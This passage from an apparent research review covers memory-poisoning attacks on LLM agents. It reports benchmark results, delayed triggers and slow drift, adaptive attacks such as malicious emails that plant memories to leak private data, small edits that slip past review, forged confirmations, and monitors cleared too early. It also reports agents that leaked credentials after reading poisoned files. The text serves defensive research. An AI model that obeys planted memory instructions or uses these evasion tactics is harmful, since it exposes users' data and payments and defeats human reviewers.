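| Memora | 99% | 93% | 20% | 30% | 67% |

A test that checked only storage would have found little difference between four of the five systems. Graphiti stores whole sessions, but its search returns only facts extracted from them, and those facts may not include the instruction. It had the lowest share of affected tasks with each of the four models tested, from 0.3% with GPT-5.4-mini to 9% with Luna. The other two models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

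These rates can be multiplied because each applies only to cases that passed the previous stage. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved the revised text in 93% of later tasks and carried out the instruction in 47% of those, which gives the 44% in the table.

The instruction also spread to entries written or rewritten after the attack. With the original text, these entries carried it into 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved it, depending on the memory system. With the revised text, they carried it into 37% to 63%. A test of human review should therefore check whether withdrawing the first entry stops the harm.

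When the memory already held the 48 conversations, the instruction affected at most about 5% of later tasks. It affected none of Letta's, although Letta had the highest share in the other two settings. So tests of memory systems with nearly empty stores may not predict how they rank with full ones. A low rate per task can also be misleading. Memora's was 5%, but 45% of its series had at least one affected task, and a single one may be enough to cause harm if the agent makes payments.

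The benchmark measures most of what a test of combined defences would need to measure, but it tests no defences, and its developers leave that to future work. GPT-5.6-Luna judged the results, including those of agents running on the same model. Each memory system used its own search method and retrieved a different amount of text, so the benchmark compares complete products.

### Harm that comes later

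An agent's immediate response to a poisoned text is a poor predictor of its later behaviour. With Graphiti, agents followed the revised instruction in 4% of the sessions where they first read it, but followed it at some later point in 30% of the series. With Mem0, the figures were 10% and 40%.

*ASEval* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked agents to read a workspace file and save its key conventions. The file contained poisoned conventions, and all 11 agents tested saved them. A routine summary soon afterwards leaked nothing, but when the user then asked for an ordinary onboarding document, every agent put full credentials in it.

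Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague looked for this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated runs of agents with memory. They studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, triggers that wait for a cue, and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the colleague writes that triggers and slow drift could escape tests that examined one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they succeeded.

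This pattern is a problem for monitoring as well as testing. A monitor that clears an agent once its behaviour returns to normal could clear it shortly before the harm. The article gives no success rates and mentions no tests of defences, so it's more useful for designing a test than for estimating the size of the risk.

No test can run long enough to rule out every delayed effect. In the mixed series of *MemoryDojo*, the share of affected tasks fell over time for four of the memory systems, but Letta's stayed at about 15% for more than 30 sessions after the attack. A test that stopped after ten sessions would have missed this difference.

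### Attackers who adapt

A defence may do well against a fixed set of attacks because nobody designed those attacks to get past it. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for a new attack against each combination of memory system and defence. Each attack was a malicious email meant to plant a memory that would make an email assistant send the attacker private information when the user later discussed a topic such as tax or health. For up to 40 rounds, an automated search varied the email, tested the variations on a simulated assistant and kept the better ones. The researchers then measured the results in a separate test environment.

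Without a defence, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% against GPT-5-mini, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four defences based on standard security principles lowered the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, and the strictest lowered it to zero in all of them. This is encouraging because the attacks had been adapted to the defences. But the defences also impaired ordinary work, sometimes prohibitively, and the effect varied widely between types of task. False findings may also be harder to contain. Software can block an agent from sending private data to a stranger because that action is distinctive, but a false entry about S leads the agent to approve a code change, which is part of its job.

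Attackers could adapt to the defences against false findings, for example by supplying many false sources that agree with each other. *MemIncept* describes an attack that plants harmless-looking records, which bias the agent only when combined. A reviewer who judges each record separately may find nothing wrong.

Removing recalled entries one at a time, as Ahad and colleagues did to trace a false policy, might help identify which entry causes a harmful action. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), an agent booking a flight recalls a suspicious-looking decoy and an ordinary-looking entry that redirects the payment. Of the two, only removing the ordinary-looking entry changes the harmful action.

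An attacker can also make changes too small to attract attention. Suppose an entry says that payments up to $1,000 need no second approval, and reviewers accept any edit that raises the limit by 5% or less. After 15 edits of 5% each, the limit is about $2,080. Reviewers would notice this if they compared each edit with the version that someone last checked against the actual policy, instead of with the previous version. Some changes are legitimate, though, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to distinguish normal learning from deliberately induced drift as an open question.

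Making a false claim look checked could do the most damage. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) discusses "authority laundering", in which an agent comes to treat a memory from a low-authority source as authoritative. In the illustrative case, the confidence cap was the only defence that stopped most of the uncheckable claims. If an attacker could mark those claims "confirmed" and the cap then let them all through, the share affecting an action would rise from 8% to 80%. A test should therefore include entries with forged confirmations.

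An attacker may even aim to make a defence reject true information. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes new rules for itself after seeing an attack. A genuine attack can lead it to store a rule that keeps blocking that attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. A verifier that learns from the entries it has refuted might be similarly vulnerable. Researchers should measure how often a defence rejects true entries both before and after an attack.

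### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested all four defences on the same agent and catalogue. Such an experiment would start with identical copies of one catalogue. Most entries would be true, and the rest would include stale facts, honest mistakes and poisoned claims, some of which the agent can check and some of which it can't. The same agent would then work through the same long series of tasks with each defence switched on or off, once with a person approving its steps and once in autonomous mode.

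Four switches and two modes make 32 combinations. But when recall is off, the other three defences have nothing to act on during the task. That leaves eight combinations with recall on and one with it off in each mode, or 18 in total.

Testing review and verification separately and then together would show whether they miss the same false entries. If review alone lets 20% of false entries through and verification alone lets 25% through, the two together should let through 5% if they fail independently. A result of 18% would mean that they mostly miss the same entries and that verification adds little. In autonomous mode, comparing no recall with recall protected by the other three defences would show whether the gain from true entries is worth the remaining risk. Repeating each comparison with a supervisor would show how many errors a person catches, including when recalled notes discourage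 the agent from asking.

Researchers running this experiment would need about 600 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of false entries affect an action. Testing all 18 combinations would take 10,800 trials for each kind of false entry. Human review is harder to test because reviewers may be more alert when false entries are common. If only 2% of the queue is false, reviewers would have to read 30,000 entries to see 600 false ones, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per entry.

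Researchers could avoid much of this work by applying every defence to every entry and recording the results without acting on them. They could then count the false entries that every defence missed, and reuse each human decision for every combination of defences. This wouldn't show how false entries spread or how attackers respond, so they would still need some full runs, with attacks adapted to the complete set of defences.

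A smaller experiment could start with the uncheckable claims. If 8% of them affect an action, 100 trials would produce about eight failures, enough to show that the 0.5% estimate doesn't apply to them.
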